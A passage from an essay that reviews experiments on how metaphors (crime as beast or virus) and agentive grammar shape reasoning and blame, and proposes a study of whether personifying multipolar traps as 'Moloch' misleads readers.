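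The finding is more of a problem for textbooks. Emmons and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, list ambiguous or misleading textbook language among the reasons people find adaptation hard to understand.

Children can also learn how natural selection works without a personification. *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection* (Kelemen et al., 2013) used a picture book to explain step by step how an invented species changed. Children between five and eight could follow the explanation and apply it to other animals, and they still could three months later. The study didn't compare the book with a personified version, so it doesn't show which would have worked better. But beginners presumably don't need a personification if children this young can learn without one. These studies didn't test Azathoth on its intended audience, adults who already think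 of evolution as the Fairy.

### Beasts, viruses and what to do about crime

The best-known experiments are about the remedies people propose for a problem. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it. Those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach people better hygiene.

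Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Everyone saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a beast "preying on" the city and the other half that it was a virus "infecting" it. Of those who made a usable suggestion, 74 percent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others wanted reforms such as better schools.

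Changing a single word had almost as much effect. But when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version that contained neither word, the two groups answered alike. The metaphor affected people's answers only when the text applied it to crime.

In another experiment, people chose what they would investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose police or prisons. The metaphor made no reliable difference when it was in the last sentence, so it seems to work by changing how people interpret what they read after it.

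Few readers noticed the metaphor's influence. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the paragraph had influenced them most, only 3 percent of readers in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second chose the metaphor. In their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it. Readers' testimony about how Moloch influenced them may therefore be unreliable.

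If calling a process a god affects readers the way calling crime a beast did, they will choose the remedy that would suit a literal god. For a wicked god, that means killing him, as Alexander wants to. But the experiments compared calling crime a beast with calling it a virus, which is nearly as alive, so they couldn't show what people would have said about crime without either metaphor.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version in which crime was just a "problem". The rest of the paragraph contained phrases like "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor, so they removed these from half of the texts. They ran the experiment once in Dutch, with 253 people, and three times in English, with 259, 252 and 1,026. The choice of word had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first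 three had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one.

In the first two experiments, people also gave their preferred measures before reading the text. Their support for enforcement rose after they read about crime, whichever version they read. Part of that rise may have occurred because the earlier questions were about the country's top ten cities, while the later ones were about a single city with soaring crime.

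Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was one of the five measures offered, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people had rated these at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated them at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one. The virus readers looked keener on enforcement if neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement, but the beast readers did if it counted as reform, by 34.0 percent to 29.6 percent. The new classification is probably better, but an effect that changes direction when one answer is reclassified is a weak basis for further conclusions.

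They avoided the problem in a second new experiment, where people could choose only between more street patrols and better schooling. The table gives the share of readers who favoured enforcement in the main experiments, using first choices and the old classification for 2014.

| Experiment | Readers | "Beast" | "Virus" | "Problem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several matching words | 485 | 74% | 56% | |
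| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | |
| 2014, the largest of four | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that 54.4 percent of the choices in the last experiment fitted the metaphor, significantly more than half. But the gap between beast and virus readers was 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, so on its own it could be due to chance. In 2011 they had written that a metaphor could divide people more than party loyalty does, but in 2015 Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, about three times as much as beast and virus readers.

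Wasserman, Hermanson and colleagues (2021) tested the beast metaphor on newer subjects. In *The Bigger Picture*, they described Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement as a "wild beast" or an "open wound", and they report that the wording affected whether people recommended public spending on social programmes or on enforcement. The study was a conference poster, and its abstract gives no effect sizes, so it does little to settle the argument.

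Research on other metaphors also suggests that the average effect is small. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing people's attitudes. Across 91 later experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical messages moved people 0.11 standard deviations further in the intended direction than plain ones. That would take an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This may be an overestimate, because the average was 0.13 for experiments published in journals and 0.05 for the rest.

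The average also combines two kinds of message with different effects: 0.04 when researchers changed only some of the words, and 0.22 when they built the whole message around a comparison, such as an election as a military campaign. By this measure, adding the name Moloch to an otherwise plain paragraph would do almost nothing, but an essay in which Moloch makes offers and demands sacrifices might do more. However, messages of the second kind usually differ in content too. An article about campaign tactics has less room to discuss policies, for example, so the metaphor may not be the only cause of the larger effect.

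Sopory and Dillard put the correlation much higher, at 0.42, for a single fresh metaphor that comes early and describes a familiar subject. The metaphor of Moloch is fresh enough for most people, but multipolar traps aren't a familiar subject, and writers often use Moloch to introduce them.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research and concluded that framing is powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. For example, someone who has just read about Moloch can still write down what each fish farmer earns.

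### Who gets the blame when a thing acts

Experiments on blame often change only the grammar of a sentence. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes one by Fausey and Boroditsky, in which a Mrs Smith reaches for her napkin. Some people read that she toppled a candle and ignited the tablecloth, while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. It is clear from both versions that she caused the fire, but people who read the first blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

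Writers can also make a thing the subject of a sentence instead of a person. Researchers have found that this leads readers to assign more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity, and makes educational material about viruses more persuasive. The 2025 experiment applied the same technique to AI. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. They read either a version in which the AI acted or one in which it was an instrument. They then rated how responsible the AI, the company that made it and the patients were, from 1 to 100. Of the 157 students who took part, 122 finished and remembered the story well enough to be included in the results. On average, they rated the company 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

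These averages didn't differ between the two versions. But many ratings were bunched at round numbers such as 0, 50 and 100, which makes averages a poor guide. The experimenters therefore also fitted a statistical model that suits such data and allows for people's experience with AI. In the model, people who read the version that described the AI as an agent held the company less responsible. They also held the AI more responsible, but only if they had little experience of AI.

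The experimenters take this as a sign that people personify what they don't understand, and that knowing a subject protects them. The result for the company doesn't fit that very well, because its responsibility dropped more among the students who knew more about AI. The study had 122 people and found no difference in the averages, so both findings need repeating.

Of these experiments, this one still comes closest to testing the complaint that Moloch excuses the people who signed the orders. Readers may blame a thing's makers less when a sentence describes the thing as acting. A god might have more effect than a chatbot because he has motives, or less because everyone knows he doesn't exist. None of the readers belonged to one side of a dispute, so the experiment doesn't test Boeree's hope that rivals who share an enemy will blame each other less.

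### An experiment with a god in it

Testing how the name "Moloch" affects readers would require describing the same trap to different groups in different ways. Alexander's lake is suitable because people's predictions can be checked against the payoffs. One group could read that Moloch is polluting the lake, another that a greedy owner called Steve is to blame, and a third only what each owner earns with and without a filter. The facts and figures would otherwise be identical.

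A fourth version should be vivid but have no character in it, perhaps a whirlpool that pulls the owners down. Thibodeau and Boroditsky rightly say that "beast" and "problem" differ in more than metaphor, because one word is also more vivid and alarming than the other. Without the whirlpool, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the Moloch version helped because it had a god in it or because it was exciting.

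To test people's predictions, the experimenter could ask whether the lake would get clean if filters dropped to 50 cents a month, if Steve sold his farm to a kinder man, or if three companies bought all the farms. Given the payoffs, the answers are yes, no and yes. People who blame Steve should do badly on the question about the kinder man. Readers of the Moloch version should do badly on the question about cheap filters if they imagine someone who wants dirty water.

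Researchers could ask people how much they blame an owner who switches off his filter after all the others have, an owner who refuses to sign a contract that binds nobody until everyone has signed, and an official who could fine polluters but doesn't bother. Defenders of the name would hope that people who read it excuse only the first owner. Those who call the name an excuse would expect these readers to blame the second owner and the official less too.

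The experimenter should ask people to propose remedies in their own words before showing them any options, and the coders who sort the answers shouldn't know which version each person read. Ngo's Carl would expect readers of the Moloch version to look for something to defeat, and readers of the plain version to ask who collects the fines. The experimenter should check in advance how people classify each remedy, to avoid another argument like the one about neighbourhood watch.

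Everyone could then read about a second trap that people can escape without fines, such as one in which two neighbours both keep a rule they hate. If the people who had read about Moloch on the lake recommended an enforcer for the neighbours too, and the others didn't, then using one name for both traps would be leading people to overlook a difference that matters.

An experiment needs more readers to detect a smaller effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in 2011, between 74 and 56 percent, it needs about 106 readers per version. For the same chance of detecting a gap like the one in 2015, it needs about 660 per version, or 2,640 for all four. An effect of 0.04 standard deviations would require about 9,800 per version, and hardly anyone choosing how to describe a lake would need to know about a difference that small.

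The experimenter should ask at the end who had already heard of Moloch, since people who know Alexander's essay would draw on his argument. Half the readers of each version could also be given no figures, to test whether mentioning the god helps mainly people who can't see the payoffs. Everyone should return after a month to explain a trap they haven't seen before, such as parents outbidding each other for houses near good schools, because the readers who got only the figures might well make the best predictions on the first day but forget what they learned by then.
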